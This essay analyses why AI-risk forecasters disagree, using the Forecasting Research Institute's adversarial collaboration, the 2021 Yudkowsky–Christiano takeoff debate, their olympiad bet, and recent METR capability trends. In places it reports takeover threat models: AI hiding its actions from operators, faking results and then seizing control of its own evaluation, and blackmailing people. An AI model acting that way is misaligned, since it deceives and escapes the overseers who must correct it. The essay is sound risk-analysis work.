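None of the questions was directly about fast takeoff, but three came close. The first was whether, by 2030, the computing power needed to match the best AI performance in some major field would fall a hundredfold within a single month. Both groups thought this unlikely unless AI had found extraordinary ways to improve its own efficiency. The second was whether an AI would, by 2030 and without being asked, write and deploy software that is better at writing AI software. The third was whether world output would grow by more than 15 per cent in any year before 2070.

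We can divide the gap between these two groups with the same formula we used for the gap between Shah and an invented pessimist. Each pair of risks in the table shows the median chance of existential catastrophe by 2100 if the answer is yes, then if it is no. We calculated the last column from those medians.

| Question | Concerned: chance of a yes | Concerned: risk if yes, if no | Sceptics: chance of a yes | Sceptics: risk if yes, if no | Share of the gap from the different chances |
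|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hundredfold efficiency gain in a month | 15% | 32%, 23% | 2% | 0.3%, 0.1% | 2% |
| AI writes and deploys better AI unasked | 10% | 30%, 21% | 2% | 0.21%, 0.1% | 2% |
| Growth above 15% in a year | 43% | 26%, 20% | 2% | 0.5%, 0.1% | 6% |

On these figures, different views about how likely such events are explain hardly any of the gap. If the sceptics became certain of a hundredfold gain in a month, their median would triple to 0.3 per cent, still about a hundredth of what the concerned group would give. Shah's estimate rose from 10 per cent to 70 per cent when he imagined a takeoff lasting a week.

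However, these events are milder than Shah's, and the first two have a deadline of 2030. A sceptic who expected a sudden takeoff in 2060 would answer no to both. The risk if the answer is no therefore includes the risk from every later takeoff, fast or gradual, so the table probably understates how much takeoff matters. The table also combines medians from different questions, and these medians may come from different people.

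Another way to test whether takeoff could explain the whole gap is to use the sceptics' overall estimate, which, as with Shah, limits how likely they can think a fast takeoff is. If they agreed with the concerned group that a fast takeoff carries a risk of at least 20 per cent, their total of 0.12 per cent would let them give it a probability of at most 0.6 per cent before 2100. Some sceptics may hold that view. But the median sceptic gave the hundredfold gain a 2 per cent chance by 2030 alone and was not much alarmed by the prospect, so it seems more likely that the groups disagree about the danger of a fast takeoff as well as its probability.

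Some individual forecasts also depart from the expected pattern. One concerned participant, whom the researchers call Pascal, thought it 75 per cent likely that by 2030 an AI would write and deploy better AI software without being asked. Pascal put the chance of existential catastrophe at only 9 per cent, or 10 per cent if that event were certain to happen.

The groups' forecasts on the growth question did not overlap. The lowest in the concerned group was 15 per cent, and the highest among the sceptics was about 11 per cent. Ten of the 22 participants said such growth would raise the risk, eight said it would lower it, and four said it would make no difference. The concerned group split six to five in favour of lower risk, but the medians in the table do not show this split.

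Both answers make sense. An economy growing at 15 per cent doubles in five years, only a little slower than the four-year doubling in Christiano's output test. Growth that fast would mean that very capable AI existed and that people had kept it under control for long enough to make money from it. One concerned participant said that if humanity survived a year like that, they would lower their estimate to about 25 per cent. For the median pair of opponents, learning whether the growth happens should increase the disagreement by about 5 per cent. It is hard to tell what a high-growth forecast implies about P(doom), whether the forecaster treats explosive growth as a sign of danger or as a sign of a survivable, gradual takeoff.

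### 2045 and 2450

The groups' views of the long run differed much more, although they nearly agreed on how likely powerful AI was to exist by 2100. The median sceptic put the chance at 90 per cent and the median concerned participant at 88 per cent. The study defined powerful AI as AI that outperforms people at the cognitive work in more than 95 per cent of economically relevant fields. It also asked when AI would displace humans as the main force determining the future, with as much power over people as people had over other species in 2023. The median answer was 2045 in the concerned group and 2450 among the sceptics, three of whom, out of eleven, said never.

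The typical sceptic expects powerful AI this century and then expects people to remain in charge for about 350 years or more. That looks like an extremely gradual takeoff. Rosenberg and colleagues list, as one of the main sources of the disagreement, how long AI will take to far surpass humans in every relevant field, but they still think the sceptics' long interval needs explaining. They called three sceptics to ask about it.

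Some of the participants' reasons concern takeoff. Sceptics expected a long tail of important tasks that AI can't do, as has happened with self-driving cars. They also thought that physical skills would lag behind cognitive ones and that AI might run out of useful training data. If they are right, AI will take a long time to go from human level to far beyond it. Concerned participants replied that human-level AI would speed up AI research, and that an AI without a robot body could act through computer systems or by paying or blackmailing people.

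Other reasons have little to do with capability. Societies might decide not to deploy powerful AI widely, or might find it too expensive. The median sceptic gave this a 20 per cent chance by 2100, compared with 4 per cent in the concerned group. AI might also stay a tool without aims of its own, or other systems might keep it in check. Somebody who expected superintelligence in 2040 but was sure that people would control it could also answer "2450" or "never". The 405-year gap between the two medians therefore reflects views on takeoff, alignment and society's response, which the survey did not separate.

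No one asked the sceptics what they would think of the risk if AI were to displace humans by 2045. A sceptic called James came closest to answering when he said his view would be substantially different for the twenty-second, twenty-third or twenty-fourth century. He thought AI that far surpasses humans would take longer to build than people expect and that, once it existed, it would take more time to become misaligned and a long time after that to kill everyone.

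Stella, a concerned participant, made the clearest connection between takeoff and risk when asked for the sceptics' best arguments. Stella wrote that most stories of AI killing everyone require one AI to be far smarter than all other agents, including other AIs. If progress is very continuous, a superintelligent system that tried to break into military computers would face many systems nearly as capable, some of which would want to stop it. Two years earlier, Aschenbrenner had given much the same reason for his low estimate.

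### Changing the outcome and the deadline

If the sceptics expect the same dangers as the concerned group, only later, the two sides should agree more about the very long run. A survey during the project tested this by asking about the next thousand years. Besides extinction, it covered a halving of the human population and a severe fall in human well-being.

| Outcome | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
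| Existential catastrophe by 2100 (final estimates) | 20% | 0.12% |
| AI kills over 60% of humanity within five years, before 2100 | 32% | 1% |
| Any of the wider set, before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| Any of the wider set, 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| Any of the wider set, 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| Any of the wider set, over the whole thousand years | 40% | 30% |

(The sceptics' three periods add up to more than their total because each figure is a separate median.)

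Over a thousand years, the groups' estimates are only 10 percentage points apart, but the concerned group puts nearly all of the danger before 2100, while the sceptics put most of it later. This is good evidence that pace matters to the disagreement. However, the wider set of outcomes also includes disasters that people cause by misusing AI, and the sceptics were slightly more worried than the concerned group about one of those, a collapse in well-being by 2100 (4 per cent compared with 2). Two people could therefore give similar thousand-year totals while one mainly feared misaligned AI and the other mainly feared misuse of AI by its owners.

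The groups differed most on the chance that AI systems would themselves cause extinction by 2100. The concerned group's median was 12 per cent for an AI causing extinction intentionally and 3 per cent for one causing it unintentionally, while the sceptics' medians were 0.02 and 0.01 per cent. For people using AI to cause extinction, the median was 0.5 per cent in the concerned group and 0.03 per cent among the sceptics.

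### Goals, survivors and society's response

Part of the disagreement is about what goals AI systems would have. Several sceptics argued that few of the vast number of goals an AI could have require anyone's death. Blake pointed out that people dislike cockroaches but nobody has tried to exterminate them all. Another sceptic expected AI to absorb human values from the human data it learns from. Concerned participants thought that almost any ambitious goal would put an AI in competition with people for energy and materials, so human extinction could be a side effect. They also worried that an AI trained to pursue a safe goal might pursue a different one in situations unlike its training.

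The sceptics also considered it extremely hard to kill everyone, because people live in so many remote places, but this explains only a small part of the disagreement. The difficulty of reaching the last survivors shouldn't affect forecasts of a disaster that kills 60 per cent of humanity, since billions would remain alive. The sceptics' median for such a disaster does rise about eightfold, to 1 per cent, but the concerned group's is still 32 times as high.

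Society's response is harder to measure. Blake thought humans had a much stronger collective instinct for self-preservation than the concerned group believed. Yet the concerned group was the one that expected governments to act. Its median estimate of the chance that by 2030 the United States would require AI systems to be tested before deployment was 80 per cent, compared with 10 per cent among the sceptics. In both groups, the median participant would not have changed their estimate of existential risk because of such a requirement. The sceptics' confidence seems to rest on a general expectation that people will react when AI causes trouble, while the concerned group seems to be pessimistic because it believes the laws it foresees won't be enough.

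That contrast fits the answers of the superforecasters who reviewed Carlsmith's premises. They thought alignment would be hard but expected people to contain the failures. In the collaboration, both groups gave a 5 per cent chance that by 2030 researchers would have a theoretical solution to the alignment problem that most people who had thought carefully about it believed should work. The sceptics gave this estimate even though they said people would probably solve alignment and control.

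Such a solution to alignment would cut the concerned group's median risk by 23 points, from 25 to 2 per cent, and leave the sceptics' unchanged. A hundredfold efficiency gain in a month would raise the concerned group's by about 7 points. Among questions that would resolve by 2030, those the concerned group found most informative were also mostly about alignment. Their top question was whether at least three of five named alignment researchers, including Christiano, Soares and Shah, would say that their own estimates had halved. War between major powers came next, then the METR question. The sceptics' list contained questions about lethal technology, AI interference in an election, and whether a developer would have to shut down an expensive system because it had sought power.

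This comparison favours alignment somewhat. The concerned group would choose the experts who judged the solution, so a yes would mean that people the group already trusted had stopped worrying. A fairer test would pair the alignment question with an equally decisive statement about takeoff, such as a guarantee that AI will take at least twenty years to go from human level to far beyond it.

### Twenty-two forecasters

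The size of the gap in this study can't be generalised to wider opinion, because the organisers chose only people from the two ends of the range. Choosing participants this way also creates correlations. Superforecasters may tend, because of temperament or training, both to expect slow change and to give low probabilities to unprecedented events. If so, a study that compares nine of them with eleven safety researchers will find that slow-takeoff views go with low estimates of catastrophe, whether or not one causes the other.

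Each group had eleven people, so many of the differences between cruxes could be due to chance. When the researchers accounted for this, only a few questions, including the METR question, kept a high rank. Most of the list might be ordered differently with other participants.

The conditional estimates are also fragile. Participants spent about ten minutes on most questions and about an hour on four. One of the questions they answered at both lengths was whether AI would cause two separate disasters by 2030, the second deadlier than the first. After ten minutes, the concerned group's median risk in that case was 37 per cent. After an hour it was 17 per cent, lower than their estimate without any disasters, presumably because some of them came to see the disasters as warning shots. One participant gave 90 per cent and another 6. Since answers to a question so central to the takeoff debate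 could reverse direction in an hour, the ten-minute answers about sudden efficiency gains deserve little weight individually.

The participants' estimates also share a weakness with Shah's 70 per cent. When asked about the risk if some event happened, participants usually considered everything they could infer from the event, not only its effects. Nobody gave estimates for several events happening together, so the study doesn't show how much of the gap a sequence of surprises might close.

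Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues (2025) later published the work in *Risk Analysis* as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*, with a subtitle about the limits of adversarial collaboration. One of those limits is trust, since each group's most informative question was whether people like themselves would change their minds. If superforecasters as a group raised their estimates of extinction to 5 per cent, the median sceptic's estimate would move to 1 per cent. If the alignment researchers halved theirs, the concerned group's median would drop to 6 per cent, and the median sceptic's estimate would not change.

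The groups also argued differently. Sceptics tended to multiply the probabilities of the steps needed for catastrophe, while concerned participants tended to multiply those of the steps needed for survival, the two formats that Soares had compared. In the comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study, one reader suggested that the concerned side has to rely on long theoretical arguments because it predicts a break with all of history. Another replied that long arguments about the future are usually wrong, and that this one's failure to persuade people with a good forecasting record is a strong sign that it is too weak. But that record comes mostly from questions about world politics that resolve within two years, and nobody yet knows how well skill at those questions carries over to predicting what AI will do by 2100.

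## The 2021 takeoff debates and the numbers before and after them

The leading advocates of sudden and gradual takeoff debated each other about a year and a half before the Forecasting Research Institute paired its sceptics with concerned researchers. Their debate offers a rough test of whether takeoff views drive estimates of catastrophe. If they do, anyone whose view of takeoff changed in the debate should have given a different P(doom) afterwards.

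Christiano published his essay in February 2018. In *Any rebuttals of Christiano and AI Impacts on takeoff speeds*, a LessWrong thread, a commenter speaking for MIRI said the lack of a proper reply did not mean Yudkowsky and Soares had come to agree with Christiano. The commenter explained that their views had many parts to set out and that they had other work to do. On 14 September 2021, Yudkowsky went through the essay point by point at the request of Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher. Christiano then joined him for a live debate.

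### Who took part

This was one of about a dozen chatroom conversations, which MIRI's index dates from 5 September to 27 November 2021. Soares, Shah, Carl Shulman, Jaan Tallinn (a founder of Skype) and Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy also took part. Cotra had written a well-known forecast of when AI would transform the world. Yudkowsky attacked her method in a separate essay, and her colleague Holden Karnofsky defended it in December. Bensinger published the logs, which total nearly 200,000 words, in *2021 MIRI Conversations* between November 2021 and early 2022. The series closed with an open discussion in early March.

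Much of this material is about how hard alignment is rather than takeoff, including the first conversations, between Ngo and Yudkowsky, and the last, between Shah and Yudkowsky. A reader whose P(doom) changed after reading the series might have been responding to either subject.

### Christiano's case

Christiano argued that before anyone can build an extremely useful machine, someone can usually build a somewhat worse one. If the machine is as valuable as powerful AI, even the worse version is worth a great deal, so many people compete to build it. They soon find the easy improvements, and the remaining ones come in small steps. Output and capability therefore rise along trends that an observer could have extrapolated.

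A critic in the online discussion objected that whether a field is crowded depends on how broadly one defines it. Few people were working on heavier-than-air flight when the Wright brothers succeeded, but more were working on flight in general, including balloons and airships. So after a sudden AI takeoff, a gradualist could always say that the decisive invention came from a small, neglected field.

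Christiano answered that a new approach usually starts out worse than the one it will replace. In a small field, nobody pays attention until the new approach pulls ahead, but in an important field investors notice it sooner, so people can watch it improve for some time before it overtakes the old one. He thought this was true of solar power, digital computers and deep learning.

Christiano applied similar reasoning to AI that improves AI in an interview on Daniel Filan's podcast AXRP, published in December 2021. If human researchers double the productivity of AI systems every year, then AI becoming as good as people at AI research is like adding a second team of the same size. The next doubling might then take six months or a year, but not a week. By that time AI would be among the most important industries in the world, because systems that good at research would be good at many other things.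 Christiano imagined a $500 billion project at Google with the whole world watching, rather than the small system that improves itself unobserved in the sudden-takeoff story.

His best guess was that it would take one to five years to go from AI that doubles human productivity to AI that makes human labour obsolete. He thought Yudkowsky would see a good chance of it taking only a month.

### Yudkowsky's case

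Yudkowsky agreed that every invention has precursors, but he denied that a precursor with nearly all of the technology must have nearly all of the effects. An hour before the first nuclear reactor sustained a chain reaction, the pile was almost critical but produced little usable power. No earlier cryptocurrency had 95 per cent of Bitcoin's ideas and a tenth of its transactions.

His main example was human evolution. He reckoned that chimpanzees have at least 95 per cent of the human brain's design but far less than 10 per cent of humanity's effect on the world. Natural selection shaped human brains for tasks such as chipping flint and outwitting other people, and the same brains later designed nuclear power plants. A small change to a design can therefore open up a huge range of abilities at once, and AI researchers might come across such a change.

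Christiano replied that evolution never selected chimpanzees for technology or science, so easy improvements in those abilities went unused. AI companies do select for usefulness, so they would make such improvements early. In *Yudkowsky contra Christiano on AI takeoff speeds*, Alexander (2022) compares evolution to a company that designs excellent products for years but has no sales department. When the company opens one, its sales jump, but only because it had missed something obvious. Yudkowsky answered that, whatever evolution was selecting for, its path shows that designs of this kind exist.

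Alexander also tries to use evolution to estimate how long AI would take to go from chimpanzee level to human level. Human abilities took about 7 million years to develop from those of chimpanzees, out of roughly 500 million years of animal evolution. The same fraction of AI's history, counted from 1955, is about one year. If the transition took a year, and chimpanzee-level AI couldn't double the economy, the takeoff would be fast by Christiano's output test. Alexander calls this comparison forced.

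Yudkowsky thought an AI's circumstances could create thresholds too. An AI that can hide 95 per cent of what it is doing has good reason to behave, because its operators would otherwise catch it. An AI that can hide everything might be only slightly more capable, but it would act completely differently because its operators would not catch it. Regulation creates another threshold, because a self-driving car adds nothing to the economy until a government allows it on the road, but an AI that can take over the world doesn't need permission. Economic statistics could therefore stay on trend even if the underlying capability rose smoothly.

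Yudkowsky also doubted that investors act on every opportunity early. The troubles of the Chinese property company Evergrande were disturbing financial markets that week, though he had read about them several weeks before. He thought markets had also reacted late to COVID and the mortgage crisis. If even stock markets could be this slow, he saw no reason why wise investment must make AI's economic effects early and smooth. Christiano noted that the market had fallen 1.5 per cent since Friday, after drifting down 2.5 per cent over two weeks, and left readers to draw their own conclusions. Yudkowsky said he had meant the wider swings around Evergrande itself.

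Yudkowsky's oldest argument was about self-improvement. Minds that ran a million times faster than ours would do a year's thinking in 31 seconds. He found it absurd to expect such minds to take a year and a half to develop the next generation of computer chips just because human engineers had. Christiano replied that AI that is mediocre at improving itself will come before AI that is great at it. Both expected a feedback loop, but they disagreed about how much the world would change while it was still weak.

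### Looking for a prediction to disagree about

Each man thought that history supported him, so they looked for something they would forecast differently. Cotra joined the search on 20 and 21 September and again from 22 to 24 September. According to MIRI's index, these conversations covered what each view predicted and then specific forecasts of AI progress. The three found few clear disagreements about the near future.

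One obstacle was that Yudkowsky expected the next few years to look ordinary. He thought the economy would stay on its trend until the end, and that AI below the threshold would earn little, like a self-driving car that can handle 99 per cent of road situations. Christiano said they both predicted that AI would resemble other technology in the near future, but they differed over where this would naturally lead. Christiano wanted Yudkowsky to name one way AI would look different before the world ended.

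They also argued over past cases. Yudkowsky cited AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, as a jump that should have surprised gradualists. Christiano looked up how fast Go programs had been improving and first estimated that AlphaZero, AlphaGo's successor, was about five years ahead of the trend. He then recalculated in Elo points, the units used to rate chess players. AlphaZero was about 3,200 points above the best program of 2012, and the earlier trend had been about 200 points a year, so DeepMind had made 16 years of progress in five. After adjusting for hardware and for problems with the ratings, he settled on about ten years ahead of the trend and agreed that this was much more than his first estimate.

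Christiano had doubled his estimate of the jump, but he didn't change his view of takeoff. He thought the jump was possible because people had invested so little in computer Go before DeepMind tried it.

In November Yudkowsky raised a newer case, a program called EfficientZero that had learned to play Atari games from the equivalent of about two hours of play. He thought this might falsify Christiano's view. One outside estimate was that an earlier method would have needed about four times as much play to do as well. Christiano replied that methods had probably improved twofold and fourfold in the two years before, that few people worked on the problem, and that it had almost no economic value. He put the chance of such a jump at around 10 per cent or somewhat higher. A forecaster who gives many separate events a 10 per cent chance should expect some of them to happen, so one such jump would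 be only weak evidence against Christiano's view.

This exchange did bring them close to a crux. Yudkowsky asked whether Christiano's view required world-changing AI to come from the profitable mainstream of research, rather than from an area that had looked unpromising a few months earlier. Christiano more or less agreed that it did, and expected such AI to come from a field much more crowded than language modelling was in 2021. A major application from a clever idea in an uncrowded field would seriously challenge his view.

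That claim is testable only if people agree in advance on what counts as major and as uncrowded. Yudkowsky asked how surprised Christiano would be if one company released really good machine translation in 2022. Christiano said he would first have to find out how much work Google was doing on translation and how much money it made. They eventually agreed on one bet, about when AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

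Differences in how Christiano and Yudkowsky made forecasts also hindered the debate. In the closing discussion, *Late 2021 MIRI Conversations*, Christiano said he had a broad distribution over possible futures and usually answered questions with probabilities. He thought Yudkowsky was overselling the approach of looking for strong regularities that should hold in every plausible future.

Matthew Gray, a commenter in the same thread, also thought people might be too optimistic about alignment because they might imagine a solution with several good properties without checking that one system could have them all. A careless forecaster could make a similar mistake with whole numbers. Half are even and half are odd, so the forecaster might multiply the two fractions and conclude that a quarter are both, when in fact none are.

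Shah answered that the mistake can go either way. Half of all whole numbers are even and a quarter are divisible by four. Multiplying these suggests that an eighth are both, but the correct share is a quarter, because every number divisible by four is even. If the conditions for survival tend to occur together, multiplying their probabilities makes the danger look greater than it is. Soares and Carlsmith had a similar argument about multiplying premises. No AI development in 2022 could have settled which kind of mistake is more common.

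### Whether the danger depended on speed

Yudkowsky and Christiano also disagreed about how much takeoff speed matters to the danger. In September, Yudkowsky asked why Christiano worried more about AI than about bioengineering. Christiano said it was mainly because of alignment, a danger he considered almost unrelated to takeoff speed. He argued that creating competitors with different goals is an easy way to lose control of the future, and that avoiding this takes deliberate effort. He thought a fast takeoff mattered mostly because it makes early preparation more useful. Yudkowsky traced much of the threat to AI that hits harder and faster and becomes too strong for anyone to adjust.

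Yudkowsky's comments on Christiano's essay suggest that expecting a gradual takeoff would not make him much less worried, although his answer suggests that it would. In the comments, he imagined developers who notice an early AI avoiding actions that they would catch, treat this as a warning shot, and stop to try to align it. He expected them to fail, and if they then held back, he expected somebody else to go ahead and destroy the world.

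In his interview with Filan, Christiano explained how he could expect a gradual takeoff and still be afraid. He considered the most sudden kind "pretty implausible", but he wasn't sure that expecting a gradual one changed his level of fear much. He compared AI systems to employees who care only about their performance reviews. If one fakes its weekly results, its managers notice later and start judging it by the month. That solves the problem, and an even longer review period solves the next one. Meanwhile, AI systems take over almost all the world's work. Eventually, their surest way to get good reviews is to take permanent control of the reviewing.

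In this story people respond to every failure they see, and every response works except the last. Christiano thought many people would feel uneasy, but stopping using the systems would be expensive, and nobody would have a simple alternative to propose. A company that held back would expect a less careful one to take its place. In 2019 Shah was optimistic because he expected people to find and fix faults as AI improved. Christiano worried that they could do this for years without fixing the underlying problem.

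### The numbers

A proper test would require each participant's P(doom) and probability of fast takeoff from both shortly before September 2021 and after March 2022. The table gives dated figures for four participants.

| Date | Person | Risk | Fast takeoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2019 | Shah | 10%; later, about 15% with sudden takeoffs included | About 8%, implied by his other figures |
| September 2021 | Soares | Over 77% by 2070, from AI that seeks power | |
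| Around the time of the debate | Christiano | | 30% by his output test; 10–20% for the kind Yudkowsky expects |
| December 2021 | Christiano | Misalignment makes the future 10–20% worse in expectation | Most sudden kind "pretty implausible" |
| April 2022 | Christiano, as reported by Alexander | | About a third |
| March 2023 | Yudkowsky, as listed by Alexander | Over 90% | |
| April 2023 | Christiano | 22% for AI takeover; 46% for a ruined future | |

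(Ngo, Cotra and Karnofsky are missing from the table, but they may have given figures elsewhere.)

Of the four, only Christiano gave risk figures close to the debate on both sides, though the first came a few months after the main conversations. He gave Filan that figure as an expected loss of 10 to 20 per cent, not a probability. He also said that a complete failure of alignment would cost nearly all of the future's value, so the figure is roughly equivalent to a 10 to 20 per cent chance of complete failure, or a higher chance of partial failures. Sixteen months later, he put the probability of AI takeover at 22 per cent, which is barely different given how rough he considered such figures.

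Christiano's view of takeoff doesn't seem to have changed either. Alexander got the one-third figure by talking to him, and wrote that Christiano "still" thought so. In an online discussion of the debate, Christiano gave nearly the same figure, about 30 per cent for a fast takeoff as defined by his output test. He had said that meeting the test's threshold would break any plausible historical precedent. Another commenter pointed out that AI Impacts had found two precedents for such an acceleration around the agricultural revolution, though on a much slower timescale. Christiano accepted the correction, while doubting the data, and did not change his estimate.

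If we combine his figures from different dates, takeoff could explain almost the whole gap between his estimate and Yudkowsky's. Suppose he gives Yudkowsky's kind of takeoff a 15 per cent chance and agrees that it would be 90 per cent likely to end in an AI takeover. It would then account for 13.5 points of his 22 per cent total, and his estimate of the risk with any other kind of takeoff would be 10 per cent. If he became certain of a sudden takeoff, his total would rise to 90 per cent.

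But if he thinks the risk is 22 per cent at any speed, takeoff explains none of the gap, and he could adopt Yudkowsky's entire view of takeoff without changing his overall estimate. His statement that the danger is almost unrelated to takeoff speed fits this second case much better.

We can say less about the others. According to MIRI's index, Yudkowsky called the situation "incredibly grim" early in September 2021 because the field had made almost no progress on alignment and he had no promising ideas for changing this. The index gives no number to compare with his later 90 per cent. Soares's estimate dates from the same fortnight as the first conversations, so it is a good starting point, but the table has no later number to compare it with.

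Shah's explanation of his estimate changed by the end of the series. In 2019, gradual takeoff was his biggest reason for optimism. In the closing thread, he said his P(doom) depended mainly on whether developers would have strong enough ways of overseeing their systems. No one knows how strong these need to be. The two explanations are compatible, since a gradual takeoff gives developers time to improve oversight. But he also said disagreements about the mechanisms of intelligence mattered far more than disagreements about how sensibly society behaves. Another participant asked what he would do differently if AI-driven growth peaked at half the rate he expected. He said it wouldn't affect his work at all, because everything relevant would happen well before the peak.

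### Did the debate change anyone's mind?

Nobody in the closing thread seems to have announced a new probability or said the debate had changed one, and Christiano didn't either when Filan asked him about takeoff. The concessions were small. Christiano made his correction about Go, and Yudkowsky volunteered in October that a new result struck him as "an iota of evidence" for Christiano's side.

The participants weren't mainly trying to agree on a probability of disaster. One reader asked in the thread what the conversations were for, since nearly everyone involved already put that probability above 5 per cent, which was reason enough to act. A reply, which credited the idea to Shah, said the useful thing was to understand each other's models of the world and converge on those, rather than on P(doom).

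They made little progress on that either. *Late 2021 MIRI Conversations* quotes Ngo as saying that Yudkowsky's intuitions about intelligence were not too implausible but couldn't support everything he based on them. Ngo doubted that more debate would help. He thought it would be more productive for other people to understand Yudkowsky's view well enough to rederive its conclusions themselves.

At least one observer did change his mind about part of the argument. In *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Alexander says Christiano convinced him that the comparison with chimpanzees deserves little weight. He was less impressed by both men's analogies, because he thought there were so many things to compare AI to that people could get whatever result they wanted. Yudkowsky preferred Bitcoin, nuclear weapons and the Wright brothers, while Christiano preferred chess engines, ships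 and world output.

Alexander also explained how the dispute affects work to reduce the risk. One advantage he saw in a sudden takeoff was that whoever builds the first powerful system could do everything right without having to lobby governments. The slower the takeoff someone expects, the more they should work on influencing governments and companies rather than on settling every technical detail in advance. So a person could change their mind about takeoff and switch to different work without changing their P(doom).

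A year later, in March 2023, Alexander published a list of well-known people's estimates of the risk, which ranged from 2 per cent for the computer scientist Scott Aaronson to over 90 per cent for Yudkowsky. The field still disagreed widely after the debate, but these overall estimates alone don't show how much of that range comes from different views about takeoff.

Even if someone's estimate had changed a lot between 2021 and 2023, it would be hard to attribute the change to the debate. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and GPT-4 in March 2023, the same month as Alexander's list. Anyone who became more worried in that period had much more to react to than the debate's chat logs, and the new models were relevant to both takeoff and alignment.

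People's timelines were also getting shorter. Christiano told Filan that AI able to do most human work much faster had a 5 to 10 per cent chance of arriving within ten years, 25 per cent within twenty and 50 per cent within forty. By 2026 he saw a serious risk of losing control within three years. Shorter timelines alone would raise a forecaster's estimate of the chance of catastrophe by any fixed date.

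The two main debaters had also defended their positions in public for years, so they were unlikely to change their minds in a few months. A better test would have been to ask newcomers for both numbers, have them read the logs, and ask again the same week.

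## What AI progress since 2021 has done to the estimates

Christiano and Yudkowsky's 2021 debate led to a single bet, which Yudkowsky won in July 2025. Researchers have also become much better at measuring how fast AI improves and how much it speeds up its own development. Both the bet and the measurements bear on whether to expect a fast takeoff. It is harder to tell whether they changed anyone's estimate of catastrophe, because people were also learning about timelines and alignment in the same years.

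### The olympiad bet

*IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (Christiano, 2022) records the terms of a bet between Christiano and Yudkowsky on the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), which gives school pupils six problems over two sessions of four and a half hours. Yudkowsky would win if an AI built before the contest took gold under those time limits in any year from 2022 to 2025. Christiano put the chance of this below 8 per cent, and Yudkowsky put it above 16 per cent. Christiano also put the chance of an AI solving the hardest problem below 4 per cent.

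Both men thought gold unlikely, so the bet could only be weak evidence about who forecasts better. Yudkowsky had given it a 16 per cent chance and Christiano 8 per cent, so by Bayes' rule an observer who had trusted them equally would now trust Yudkowsky twice as much. If no AI had won gold, the observer would have favoured Christiano by a factor of only 1.1 (92 per cent divided by 84). Christiano later added that neither of them had thought about the question carefully, so a smaller update would be reasonable.

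He also wrote down in advance how a gold medal would change his forecasts. His probability of a hard takeoff might rise from 30 to 50 per cent, and his probability of transformative AI by 2040, meaning AI that changes the world as much as the industrial revolution did, from 25 to 40 per cent. The first change takes the odds from 3:7 to 1:1, which implies that he thought gold 2.3 times as likely in a world heading for a hard takeoff as in any other. Because he expected AI to fail, a failure should have lowered his 30 per cent only to about 28.

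In July 2025, Google DeepMind and OpenAI each announced a language model that had solved five of the six problems and scored 35 points out of 42, exactly the threshold for gold. Luong and Lockhart (2025) presented Google's result in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*, and the olympiad's president confirmed the score. OpenAI did not take part officially; according to *OpenAI Claims IMO Gold Medal* (2025), three former medallists graded its proofs. A commenter under Christiano's post later reported that he had confirmed the outcome. Neither model solved the sixth and hardest problem, so Christiano's more confident prediction held.

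Shortly before the contest, Christiano explained his forecast on the page of a prediction market about the bet, *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*. He wrote that public progress in AI mathematics had been near the 90th percentile of what he had expected. He attributed his low number partly to a tendency to overestimate how hard tasks are in a familiar field. In 2021 he had first thought that gold by 2025 was out of the question. He raised his estimate that week after looking at old problems, but thought a wish to be consistent had kept it too low.

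Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that the medal owed a lot to an easy paper. The American team's coach rated the five problems that the models solved at 25 or less for difficulty, and the sixth at 50. AI systems had already solved a problem rated 30 in an American contest and one rated 40 at the 2024 olympiad. Only one other olympiad since 2000 had five problems this easy. In 2022 Christiano had worried that AI would get an easy paper, because it had four contests in which to get one. With a more typical paper, the same models might have missed gold and he would have won the bet. The progress Epoch AI did see was in reliability, since the models had one submission per problem and made no logical slips in the five they solved.

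The mathematician Terence Tao raised a different difficulty, that a team that might not reach bronze under standard conditions could reliably win gold if it had several days per problem, or if its leader submitted only the best of six attempts. Christiano had dealt with some of this in advance by ruling out results from a company that ran a hundred separate attempts and reported the one that worked, or that adjusted its system after seeing the problems.

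The date of the medal favoured Yudkowsky, but the way it came about looks more like Christiano's picture of takeoff, because no single project was far ahead. *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* (2025), by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, recounts how the two companies reached the same score within days of each other using general language models. Google had scored 28 points the year before with a more specialised system. A smaller company, Harmonic, solved the same five problems with formal proofs. On the other hand, Noam Brown of OpenAI said his company's result came from a small team and a research idea few people had believed in, and that it surprised many of his colleagues.

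Other forecasters had been surprised earlier. In July 2021 the median forecast for the first gold medal by an AI was 2043. A year later it was 2029, and it then moved to 2028 and later to 2026. Most of the change came three years before the medal, so anyone who followed those forecasts had little left to learn from it. The superforecasters in the 2022 tournament predicted 2035, which was ten years too late.

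Christiano had also said that the bet would give little evidence about whether progress is smooth in crowded and valuable fields, which is the centre of his case for gradual takeoff. This was because in 2022 few people worked on automated theorem proving, it made little money, and there was almost no trend to extrapolate. After the medal, one reader of his post wrote that they had lost track of the models of the world behind the disagreement.

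### Steep trends without a jump

Language models are now a better test than olympiad mathematics of how progress happens in a crowded and valuable field. In his November 2021 conversation with Yudkowsky, Christiano described language modelling as three or four orders of magnitude smaller than the semiconductor industry. It has since become the kind of busy field from which he expected world-changing AI to come, and two series of measurements track its progress.

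METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. In METR's January 2026 table, *Time Horizon 1.1*, the horizon is 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 (released in March 2023) and 214 minutes for GPT-5 (August 2025). In spring 2026, METR put an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos at 16 hours or more, but it considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. The January table gives a doubling time of 89 days since 2024, compared with about 196 days over the whole period since 2019. Later estimates of the doubling time, such as one by the UK's AI Security Institute, are closer to four months.

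Epoch's Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one score. Epoch found that the best score rose about 90 per cent faster after April 2024 than before, and it has since climbed by a fairly steady 14 or 15 points a year.

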